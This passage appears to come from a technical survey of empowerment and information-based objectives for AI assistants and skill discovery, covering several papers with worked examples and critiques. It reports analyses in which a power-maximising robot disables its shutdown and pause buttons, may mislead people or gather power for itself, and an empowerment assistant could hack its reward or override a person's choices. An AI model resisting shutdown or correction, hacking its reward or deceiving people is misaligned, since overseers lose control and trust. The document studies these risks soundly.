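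Suppose a person always takes the same corridor. If the assistant clears another corridor, the person's empowerment may rise because they have another place to go, but their effective empowerment does not, because they never go there. Myers and colleagues see this as an advantage because the assistant concentrates on outcomes the person is likely to want. But the assistant also gets no credit for clearing an emergency exit until the person starts to use it.

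The assistant estimates the objective with a pair of InfoNCE critics, as in the tests of language-model agents. Both receive the current state and the assistant's action, but only one receives the person's action. The difference between their scores is, up to a constant, an estimate of

log₂ [ p(s* | sₜ, aₜ) / p(s* | sₜ) ],

which is how much more likely the person's action made that future. The assistant receives this estimate as its reward and learns by reinforcement learning.

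For example, suppose a person in a hall pushes the left or the right door with equal probability. If both doors are locked, the person stays in the hall either way, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0 bits. If the assistant unlocks both, the person's final position has a probability of 1 given the push and 1/2 without knowing the push, so the ratio is 2 and the reward is 1 bit. For this single push, unlocking only one door also earns 1 bit, because the person's position is still enough to tell which door they pushed.

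Myers and colleagues prove a link between this objective and the person's own reward:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where e is 2.718 and β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones. The inequality gives a minimum for the average reward, but only under several assumptions:

- The person chooses better actions with higher probability, according to a standard formula for imperfectly rational choice.
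- The person's goals are spread evenly over all ways of distributing reward among the possible states.
- Every state can be reached from the start under some combination of behaviours by the person and the assistant.
- The horizon is long enough, which means that γ is close to 1.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about goals, which treats a kitchen with all the plates on the floor as at least as likely a goal as one with dinner on the table. The average could therefore improve while the few goals that people actually have become harder to achieve. Raising the minimum also doesn't guarantee a higher reward. For a given amount of effective empowerment, the minimum falls as β rises, so the guarantee is weakest for the people who pursue their goals most reliably.

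The experiments used simulated people. On the grid with two blocks, the new method eventually did as well as AvE, though it learned more slowly. With five or more blocks it did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tested both methods on Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

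| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant trained on effective empowerment scored highest in every kitchen. But an assistant that moved at random matched or beat the one that inferred rewards in two of the three kitchens, so these results are not strong evidence against good reward inference. In one run, the empowerment assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, following the person's choice instead of finishing a pot that was nearly full.

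The assistant must observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them, which would be slow and possibly risky with real people. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit that ability, a form of reward hacking. Anyone who reversed the sign of the objective would have an agent that reduces a chosen person's control.

### Finishing the predictable part of a program

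When a coding assistant suggests a long block of code, it often makes a wrong assumption that the programmer then has to find and fix. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Empower, a method that trains a language model to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

The method needs only finished programs. For each program, it picks a random point and looks at what comes next, one token at a time, where a token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of one. A language model π̂ estimates the probability of the actual continuation, and the method keeps the longest piece for which

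−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η.

The assistant then learns to write that piece and stop. The threshold η limits the total unpredictability of the piece, and less predictable tokens use up more of that limit.

Suppose a programmer has a list called `prices`, whose length is `n`, and has just typed `for i in range(`. The finished program goes on to check whether each price is above a limit. With made-up but plausible probabilities, the costs add up as follows:

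| Next piece of the program | Probability | Total cost so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| `n` | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| `):` | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| New line and indent | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| `if` | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| `prices[i]` | 0.80 | 1.95 |
| `>` | 0.40 | 3.28 |
| `limit` | 0.30 | 5.01 |

With a threshold of 0.32, which Ellis and colleagues used with simulated programmers, the assistant learns to finish the first line and stop, leaving the programmer to decide what the loop should do. With a threshold of 4, which they used in their study with real people, it continues to `if prices[i] >`, so it has decided that the loop needs a test and which way the comparison should go. A threshold of 4 bits allows continuations with an estimated probability as low as 1 in 16, so the assistant in the study with real people learned to write considerably more than the obvious.

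### What the tests of Empower found

Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained with Empower. The other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant (p = 0.015). This p-value matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Empower's suggestions were preferred for relevance by 61% of participants, which was not statistically significant. Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, a 31% higher rate for Empower (p = 0.0002). Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333.

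These figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. People deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower (9.56 compared with 12.91), but its suggestions were also about half as long (43.6 characters on average compared with 82.2). The study therefore shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted them less and wrote less. It can't show whether they liked Empower because it stopped at the right places, since the study included no assistant that wrote equally short suggestions but stopped elsewhere. Preferences and acceptance rates also don't show whether people wrote better programs.

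The simulations did measure whether programs worked. A language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding its own code. With Gemma-3-27B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, 17.6% of programs passed all tests after Empower training, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the rates were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Llama-3.3-70B also accepted suggestions from one alternative, the untrained model limited to 10 tokens, more often than it accepted Empower's. Fewer of the resulting programs worked, so a high acceptance rate alone is not good evidence of help.

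The 2025 abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline in these simulations. That version's results tables show average gains of roughly 90% to 120%, depending on the baseline and the simulated programmer. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, omits the 192% gain and the 38% reduction in suggestions but still includes the 78% preference and the 31% higher acceptance rate.

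### How closely the stopping rule tracks empowerment

Ellis and colleagues connect the rule to effective empowerment in two steps. Let X be the next token the programmer would write and F the future text. Effective empowerment never exceeds the uncertainty about the next action, which here is X:

I(X; F | text so far) = H(X | text so far) − H(X | F, text so far) ≤ H(X | text so far).

Ellis and colleagues then estimate the entropy on the right from a single sample, as −log₂ of the probability that a language model gives to the token the programmer wrote. They call this estimate a rough approximation. If a token is predictable, the programmer has little influence by writing it, so the assistant can write it instead.

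An upper bound can show that a token carries little information about the future, but not that it carries a lot. In the formal model, however, the bound may be tight, because programmers only add text and never delete any. If F is the whole program at a later time, it contains X, so H(X | F, text so far) is zero and the information equals the entropy. The objective then measures how unpredictable a decision is and ignores how much it matters. Choosing between `i` and `idx` as a variable name counts for as much as choosing between two algorithms, if both choices are equally hard to predict.

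Using a single sample causes a different error. Suppose nine programmers in ten write `<` and one in ten writes `<=`, and the model's probabilities match. The entropy is 0.469 bits, which is above the threshold of 0.32, but the rule uses only what one programmer wrote. If it was `<`, the surprisal is 0.15 bits and the training text may continue past the decision. If it was `<=`, the surprisal is 3.32 bits and the text stops. The rule thus detects surprising choices, and the assistant will usually write `<` for the programmer who needed `<=`. Choosing between the two is a common source of bugs, and the method is supposed to leave such decisions to people.

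The rule can also stop where there is no decision to make. The bound applies to one token, but the budget covers the whole continuation, so small uncertainties add up. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a budget of 0.32 bits runs out after ten tokens, even in the middle of routine code.

The training doesn't measure what the programmer can do after accepting a suggestion, whereas the method of Myers and colleagues rewards the assistant according to the effects of the person's later actions. The theorem about rewards from Myers and colleagues doesn't apply here either, because it requires γ close to 1 and Ellis and colleagues set γ to 0. Even the programs used for training came from a language model, either Gemma-3-27B or Llama-3.3-70B, depending on which one played the programmer.

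The boundary between routine and decision also depends on the model that estimates the probabilities. In the experiments, this model was given the code but not the problem the programmer was solving, so many choices were hard to predict. A stronger model with information about the problem and the programmer's habits would predict more of those choices. With the same threshold, it would select longer continuations, and an assistant trained on them would leave less for the programmer to decide. If the model could predict the programmer perfectly, the rule would never make the assistant stop.

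## When more human empowerment leaves people worse off

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give two examples in which maximising a person's empowerment, which is meant to help with whatever the person wants, fails to do so. In one, empowerment is higher when the person can't reach any of their goals. In the other, a related measure stays the same while the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero. They disclose in their preprint, dated 4 November 2026, that Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted the text, carried out the derivations and wrote the code while one of the authors steered the work. Claude's role is a reason to check the examples by hand, and both are small enough to check that way.

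### Control over things nobody cares about

A person stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, and wants to be in a particular one. The hall also has a board of seven switches that control nothing. In each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait, and anyone who enters a room stays there. The assistant doesn't know which room the person wants, and it has to choose between a setting where the switches can be flipped but all the doors are locked and one where the doors open but the switches are stuck.

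With the switches working, the person has eight distinguishable moves at each step, because they can flip one of seven switches or leave the board as it is. Trying a locked door has the same effect as waiting. Three steps allow 8³ = 512 different courses of events, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With the doors working, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps or stay in the hall throughout. That allows 13 courses of events and gives an empowerment of log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximises empowerment locks all the doors.

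The ranking is the same whether we count whole sequences of events, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, or only final states, as Klyubin and colleagues originally did. Counting final states after three steps, the switches can be left in 64 different positions (6 bits), while the doors let the person reach five places (2.32 bits). A longer horizon widens the gap. If we count whole sequences over ten steps, the switches give 30 bits and the doors give 5.36.

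The example is contrived in that the harm arises only if the assistant has to choose between working doors and working switches, as it would if time or money were short. If it could leave both working, empowerment would be higher than under either setting, and nobody would be locked in. The rest of the example is more realistic, because people usually have few goals compared with the number of things they could influence. Someone may care whether a room is clean but not where each particle of dust lies. Designers could leave the switches out of the state, but they would then have to decide what matters to people.

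### Controls that do the wrong thing

One possible fix is to count only information about the person's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the mutual information between the goal a person pursues and the resulting course of events. If the four rooms are equally likely goals, goal revelation is 0 bits with the doors locked and 2 bits with them open, so open doors score higher on this measure.

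Goal revelation, the information that a result gives about a person's goal, can stay the same when scrambled controls leave the person worse off. Suppose a person has two equally likely goals and a button for each. A button works 90% of the time, and otherwise the machine stops in a way that looks the same whichever button the person pressed. An observer can identify the goal from the result nine times in ten and learns nothing the tenth time, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone swaps the wiring, so each button produces the other result. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify the goal nine times in ten, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, even though the person's success rate has fallen from 90% to zero.

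This is relabelling invariance again, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that no measure with that property can guarantee a minimum rate of success.

By their account, Reddy, Levine and Dragan had pointed out a one-step version of this problem in 2022. Randomly permuting the keys of an assistive interface doesn't change the mutual information between the user's command and the next state. To address this, Reddy and colleagues added a second term to the objective, the mutual information between the current state and the user's command, assuming that people give noisier commands while adapting to an unintuitive interface.

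Suppose a target appears on the left or the right with equal probability. With sensible keys, a user might press the correct key 95% of the time, which gives 1 − h(0.05) = 0.71 bits of mutual information between target and command. With swapped keys, the same user might get confused and manage only 70%, which gives 0.12 bits, so the extra term favours the sensible keys. But this depends on the user being confused. Someone who never noticed the swap and kept pressing the old keys would still produce 0.71 bits while missing nearly every target.

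### From capability to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect these measures to capability, the probability that a person would attain a given goal if they pursued it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, proposed capability as the basis for measuring human power. (Heitzig is also a co-author of the preprint.) The result is a chain of inequalities:

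floor set by capability ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

To see where the floor comes from, suppose the person has a 90% chance of reaching whichever of the four rooms they want. An observer who guesses the goal from the room the person enters is right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are usually right, then limits the observer's remaining uncertainty to at most h(0.1) + 0.1 log₂ 3 = 0.63 bits. The observer started with 2 bits of uncertainty, so the events must have revealed at least 1.37 bits.

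The second inequality holds because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so events can't carry more information about the goal than the actions contributed to those events. Directed information measures this contribution step by step, which is necessary because people react to what they see. The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum directed information over all ways of behaving, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

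The examples show how far apart the measures can be (all but the success rate are in bits):

| Situation | Success rate | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors open, person goes straight to the room they want | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |
| Doors locked, person keeps trying the same door | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Doors locked, person flips switches or waits at random | 0% | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
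| Two buttons that work, pressed once | 90% | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same two buttons, swapped | 0% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

High capability guarantees some goal revelation, which in turn guarantees some directed information and empowerment. The reverse is not true for any of these. Empowerment can be high without goal revelation, as in the locked-doors example, and goal revelation can be high without capability, as in the swapped-buttons example.

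The third row also shows a problem with measures of what people actually do, such as effective empowerment. Directed information is the sum of goal revelation and the influence of actions that the goal doesn't explain. If a person pursues their goal without hesitation, the goal and the situation determine every action, so the second part is zero. The total then can't exceed the uncertainty about the goal, which is 2 bits for four rooms. This limit doesn't apply to random behaviour. With the doors open, a person who walks straight to the right room generates 2 bits. A person who picked one of the 13 courses of events at random would generate 3.70 bits, but would enter the right room only 3 times in 13.

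An assistant rewarded for realised influence could therefore score higher with someone who is indecisive than with someone who knows what they want. It might even raise its score by keeping a person undecided.

### How often the measures disagree

The locked doors and swapped buttons are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person with five equally likely goals picks the best of eight actions, whose outcomes have random probabilities. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits.

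The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.75. The same state ranked highest on both measures in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so the coin flip that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use for comparison is too high a baseline. Near misses were also common, and the state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment.

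These figures favour empowerment because the simulation excludes both failures described above. Every outcome is one of the person's possible goals, so there are no useless switches, and nobody has scrambled the controls. Even so, agreement fell as the number of goals and actions grew, from a correlation of 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions.

The simulation also showed two reasons why events don't fully reveal a person's goal. An observer started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about which of five goals the person had. Events left 1.69 bits unresolved because different actions could lead to the same outcome. Another 0.14 bits remained because two goals sometimes had the same best action. If a hundred goals led to only two kinds of behaviour, events could never reveal more than 1 bit about which goal a person had.

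Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a version of the floor for monitoring deployed systems. It uses the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they pursued, P, and the average number of goals that each course of events satisfies, K. With N possible goals, goal revelation is at least

P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)].

With four goals, a 90% success rate and one satisfied goal per interaction, the formula gives 1.37 bits, as before. But if the system always takes people to a room they did not want, the success rate is zero and the formula still gives log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits. Anyone using it therefore has to check the success rate too, which requires knowing what each person was trying to do, and logs often don't record that. The preprint recommends the formula for monitoring only, because rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

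### Options that people want to use up

In the comments beneath Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, readers raised several objections that concern much more ordinary choices. Charlie Steiner objected, as another commenter summarised it, that an AGI trying to empower him would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them. Other examples were a tourist who takes a submarine trip deep in the ocean and a protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree. Both deliberately give up options for a while, so an assistant that maximises empowerment has a reason to stop them. The same commenter cited the copilot in Du and colleagues' lunar lander game, which hovered when its empowerment bonus was too large.

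Cannell accepted part of this. He replied that empowerment stands in only for the long-term part of what people want, and that an AGI could learn the short-term part from people directly. He thought the lander game was too short to be a fair test, and that landing would be the most empowering choice if fuel were limited and the pilot could live for years afterward.

The commenter answered that the outcome then depends on where the long term begins. If the horizon is too short, the assistant hovers, and if it is too long, the assistant never lets anyone spend their money. Cannell's concession also weakens the idea's original appeal, because the assistant would again need a model of what people value, at least for the short term.

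Another objection is that an AGI could raise a person's empowerment by changing the person. One commenter imagined an AGI that spends Monday gathering resources for the person to use from Tuesday onwards, and another that spends Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, so that they gather more resources themselves. The first outcome is good and the second is bad, but the commenter could not see how the two would differ under the formula.

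Cannell replied that an AGI more capable than people would produce more wealth by doing the work itself than by brainwashing anyone. This makes brainwashing inefficient, but not wrong under the objective. In the essay he also accepts that an AGI would eventually want to change some aspects of people's minds, and says the changes would probably be in their long-term interest.

The hardest case came from a commenter, JenniferRM, who asked what would happen if she decided to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell agreed that a system optimising only for her empowerment would try to prevent this. He argued that any fully aligned system would also prevent suicide, because suicidal wishes come from suffering that it could relieve. One reply was that if a person has to overpower or negotiate with the system to get something they might validly want, the problem of corrigibility (keeping an AI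 open to correction by people) has returned. Cannell argues in his essay that corrigibility is useful only if the system's objective is not already right. The disagreement matters beyond this extreme case because people need a way to overrule a system whose objective is even slightly wrong, and a system that maximises their empowerment may treat some of their decisions as losses to prevent.

### What happens to bystanders

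Most work on human empowerment considers one person and one assistant. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues add a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant doesn't serve. They compare the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode, measured in bits, under the trained assistant and under a reference assistant that acts at random. If the total is lower under the trained assistant, it has disempowered the bystander.

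The theorem describes when this happens. Suppose that some actions help the user but each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least δ bits, and that the trained assistant takes them η more times than the reference assistant does, with later actions counting for less. The bystander loses overall if η × δ exceeds everything the bystander gains in other ways. This is close to bookkeeping, but it shows that the layout must offer opportunities to harm the bystander and the assistant must take them often.

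Yang and colleagues tested this in Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square, and when either of them reaches it, a new one appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by reinforcement learning, either to raise the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal. Its reward never includes the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 random 5-by-5 layouts for each row:

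| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar rates when the assistant could only reach nearby boxes. The empowerment objective was less harmful in the last two rows, and both differences were statistically significant. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it may not need to get in the bystander's way.

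Freezing had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant computed the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

In the layouts with the greatest losses, the assistants caused harm in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them would not have helped the user.

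In the third case, whether the bystander counts as disempowered depends on the baseline. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander, so an assistant that leaves the box alone is disempowering by comparison. If the baseline is having no assistant, the bystander loses nothing when the box is left alone.

There are other reasons not to read the percentages as a forecast for shared homes or offices. The program that generated the layouts put the user in a cramped position with boxes around them. The paper mentions no minimum size for a loss, so if an assistant had no systematic effect, random variation alone could produce a "loss" in about half the layouts. The 96% is well above that level, but most of the other figures are not. The estimator also assumes that everyone except the person it is measuring acts at random, including the assistant, so it can detect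 that the assistant has put a box in the way but not that the assistant intends to keep it there. The experiments do show that an assistant can harm a bystander without any incentive to do so, and that the choice of objective matters more as the assistant becomes more capable.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts where people had to pick up a key before reaching their goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

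### Counting the goals that people can reach

A sum of bits allows one person's gain to outweigh another's loss. If two people have 1 bit each, an assistant could take the only bit from one of them and still raise the total by giving the other 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham designed an objective that addresses both this problem and the problem of control that nobody wants. It starts from capability, C(s,g), the probability that a person in state s would attain goal g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. A person's individual power is

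I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over a set of possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. For example, adding a goal that the person can't reach must not change their power, and power over two unrelated matters must add up. Another axiom favours reliable success. With ζ = 2, which they recommend, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A person with a 50% chance of attaining any of four goals has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

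The next formula combines the power of different people:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s)),

where the sum runs over people and ξ, which is positive, sets how strongly the objective protects those with little power. The axioms here require that everyone counts equally, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, and that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. With ξ = 1 and two people who have 1 bit each, P is −log₂ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0. If one of them loses that bit, the sum is greater than 1 however much the other gains, so P is negative and the trade is always bad.

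This protection weakens as the population grows. With ξ = 1, raising two other people from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each is enough to justify taking one person's last bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to k others can justify taking someone's last bit if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to 8 billion others would therefore require ξ to be about 33, at which point the objective would depend almost entirely on the least powerful person's power.

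Two further steps combine power over time and over uncertain futures, again with an aversion to very low values. The robot then maximises the result only softly, choosing each action with a probability that doubles β times for every extra bit of long-term power. If β = 3, an action expected to give 1 bit more is 8 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham chose this because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that pushed the measure as high as possible might sacrifice them. The drawback is that the robot sometimes takes actions it expects to be worse.

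### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham analyse the robot's behaviour in simple models, without experiments. In one model, a person gives the robot an order but has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step. With a slight discount for delay, the person's capability is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation first. Asking a second time lowers capability slightly, so the robot asks once and then obeys. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because the empowerment measure doesn't include people's mistakes.

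The robot would also limit the number of options it offers, since people choose less reliably from a long menu. The best number is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably the person chooses. With b = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, but the person would pick the one they want only about 53% of the time. Whenever ζ = 2, people choose correctly from the best menu only slightly more than half the time, because a longer menu makes up for the extra mistakes. For a success rate of about 90%, ζ would have to be around 10. The recommended value of ζ therefore gives considerable weight to having many options, even if the person is more likely to get the wrong one.

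In another model, the robot can disable a button that pauses it and a button that destroys it. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently remove the power it gives people. It may disable the pause button too if it expects people to press either button often, or if its help greatly increases their power. On this analysis, the most useful robots would have the strongest reason to resist being paused.

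Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to make binding commitments, follow social norms and usually share resources equally. But they say it might also gain more power for itself than for people, or mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them attain their goals.

### The goals and the model of the person

How well capability handles the earlier examples depends on two things that designers have to supply. The first is the set of goals. If the goals are the four rooms, opening the doors gives the person 2 bits of power, while locking them makes every goal unattainable. If the designers instead count every final state of the hall as a goal, the person can bring about any of 64 final switch positions with the doors locked (6 bits) but only 5 final states with them open (2.32 bits), so the robot locks the doors again. Heitzig and Potham treat each final outcome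 as a separate goal in some of their simple models.

The axioms don't help here because they weight every goal in the set equally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could game the choice of goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could learn which goals are likely and weight them accordingly, which would move it back towards inferring what people want.

The second is a model of how people behave when they pursue a goal. If the model correctly predicts that a person will press the old buttons after someone swaps the wiring, the calculated capability is zero and the robot has a reason to fix the wiring. If the model wrongly predicts that the person will adapt, the calculated capability stays at 90% and the robot leaves the buttons as they are. Heitzig and Potham warn of such "wishful thinking" and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

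The floor under goal revelation applies to the person in the model, and it extends to the real person only as far as the model is accurate. An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), deliberately made the model unrealistic in one respect. Its robot assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it has not ruled out. This gives the robot a reason to make promises, since each promise rules out some bad actions and lets people plan with more confidence.

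## Maximising information to obtain diverse behaviour

Reinforcement learning normally needs a separate reward for every task. Skill discovery is meant to prepare an agent before anyone has chosen a task, by having it learn many different behaviours with no outside reward. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a random code, such as a number from 1 to 8. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the code from the states the agent visits. The agent earns a reward when the prediction is correct, so it learns to behave recognisably differently for each code. The behaviour for each code is called a skill.

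### The objective behind DIAYN

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the best-known method, DIAYN. With Z for the code, S for a visited state and A for an action, it maximises

F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S).

The first term rewards reaching states that reveal the code. The middle term rewards acting as randomly as possible, which should push the skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly must stay far from the states other skills visit to avoid being mistaken for them. The last term penalises actions that reveal the code when the state does not, because an outside observer can't see an action that has no effect, such as how hard a robot arm grips a cup that stays still.

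Here I(S;Z) is H(Z) − H(Z|S), and I(A;Z|S) is H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z). When both are put into the formula, H(A|S) cancels, which leaves

F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

H(Z) is a constant, because DIAYN always draws the codes with equal probability. The learning algorithm takes care of H(A|S,Z) by adding a bonus for random actions, with a weight of 0.1. That leaves H(Z|S), which depends on the unknown probability of each code given a state. The discriminator's guess q(z|s) takes its place, which turns the objective into a lower bound of Barber and Agakov's kind. The reward for being in state s with code z is then

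r = log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z).

With eight codes, −log₂ p(z) is 3. The agent earns 3 bits at a step if the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 1, 0 bits if it gives the chance probability of 1/8, and −3.64 bits if it gives 0.01. Without the constant 3, no reward would be positive, and the agent would do best to end each episode as early as it could.

DIAYN found a surprising range of behaviour on simulated robots. A two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, flip and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and walk along many curves, though never in a straight line. Some skills did well on standard benchmark tasks even though the agent had never received the tasks' rewards. When Eysenbach and colleagues trained the best skill for a task further on the real reward, it learned faster than a network that started from scratch. That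 comparison leaves out the time spent discovering the skills, so it is fair only if practice without a reward uses few resources or serves many tasks.

### Final states, visited states and next states

Two related methods use the same idea with different variables. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, maximises the mutual information between the code and the final state of an episode, given the starting state. Two codes that lead to the same final state therefore count as one. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, DADS, by Sharma and colleagues, maximises the mutual information between the code and the next state, given the current one. It rewards skills whose next states are predictable given the code but varied across codes.

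An example shows why the choice matters. Suppose twelve rooms form a ring and an agent starts in room 12 with one of two codes. In the first case, one code sends it to room 3 and the other to room 9, where it stays for the rest of a long episode. In the second case, one code sends it once around the ring clockwise and the other sends it once around anticlockwise.

| Pair of skills | Final state (Variational Intrinsic Control) | Visited states (DIAYN) | Next state given the current one (DADS) |
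|---|---|---|---|
| Go to room 3 or room 9 and stay | 1 bit | Close to 1 bit | Close to 0 bits |
| One lap clockwise or anticlockwise | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The laps visit the same rooms and end in the same place, so only the order of the rooms distinguishes them. By contrast, when an agent is in room 3, its current state already identifies its code, so its next state adds no information about the code. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives a more practical example, in which a robot could put a spoon in a mug by placing it there or by scooping it up with the mug. DIAYN discourages the robot from learning both skills, because they end in the same state.

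The methods also differ in how they choose the codes. Variational Intrinsic Control learns how often to use each one, which makes its objective a form of empowerment with codes in place of actions. But codes with more distinctive behaviour can come up more often, so they get more of the training and become more distinctive still. When Eysenbach and colleagues ran the method on the half-cheetah, it soon used only a handful of codes, which is why DIAYN keeps the probabilities fixed. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that one version of Variational Intrinsic Control also computes a biased reward when the environment is random.

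### Eight rooms or eight cells

With eight equally likely codes, I(S;Z) can't exceed H(Z) = 3 bits. An agent reaches this maximum if it goes to a different distant room for each code, but also if it steps onto a different one of eight neighbouring cells and stays there. Relabelling the states doesn't change their mutual information with the codes, so the objective doesn't depend on how far apart the states are, although designers wanted skills that lead to widely separated states.

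The objective may even score nearby skills higher. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, the eight cells are two steps from the start, and the distant rooms lie beyond a corridor that every route shares for the first 20 steps. Nobody can tell the codes apart in the corridor, so those steps earn nothing:

- Standing in one of eight nearby cells earns about 98 × 3 = 294 bits.
- Walking to one of eight distant rooms earns about 80 × 3 = 240 bits.

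The bonus for random actions has the opposite effect, but it is too small to change the result. If the agent can move in four directions or stay put, the bonus is at most 0.1 × log₂ 5 = 0.23 bits a step, or 23 bits over the episode, which is less than the 54-bit gap.

Eysenbach and colleagues wrote that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse, and they introduced the randomness to address this. When they tested an agent that started in a hallway, its skills overlapped there and spread out in the large room beyond, as intended. But that agent had a reason to leave the hallway, because it had more freedom to move in the room. An agent whose skills can already be recognised near the start has no such reason to leave.

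Belikov describes an agent that starts at the centre of a circle. It can earn its reward by dividing the circle into thin slices, one for each code, then taking a tiny step into the right slice and stopping. Adding more codes may only make the slices thinner. A robot arm can similarly earn its reward by waving in patterns that are easy to classify. In a navigation task reported in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025), none of the skills that DIAYN learned reached the goal, because skills could differ in too many ways that had nothing to do with reaching it.

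Designers can narrow the ways in which skills differ by giving the discriminator only part of the state. For the ant, Eysenbach and colleagues gave it only the position of the body's centre of mass, so skills had to differ in where they took the robot. The ant then did better at walking to a series of waypoints. This works because a person has chosen which differences count.

### Which skills the objective can find

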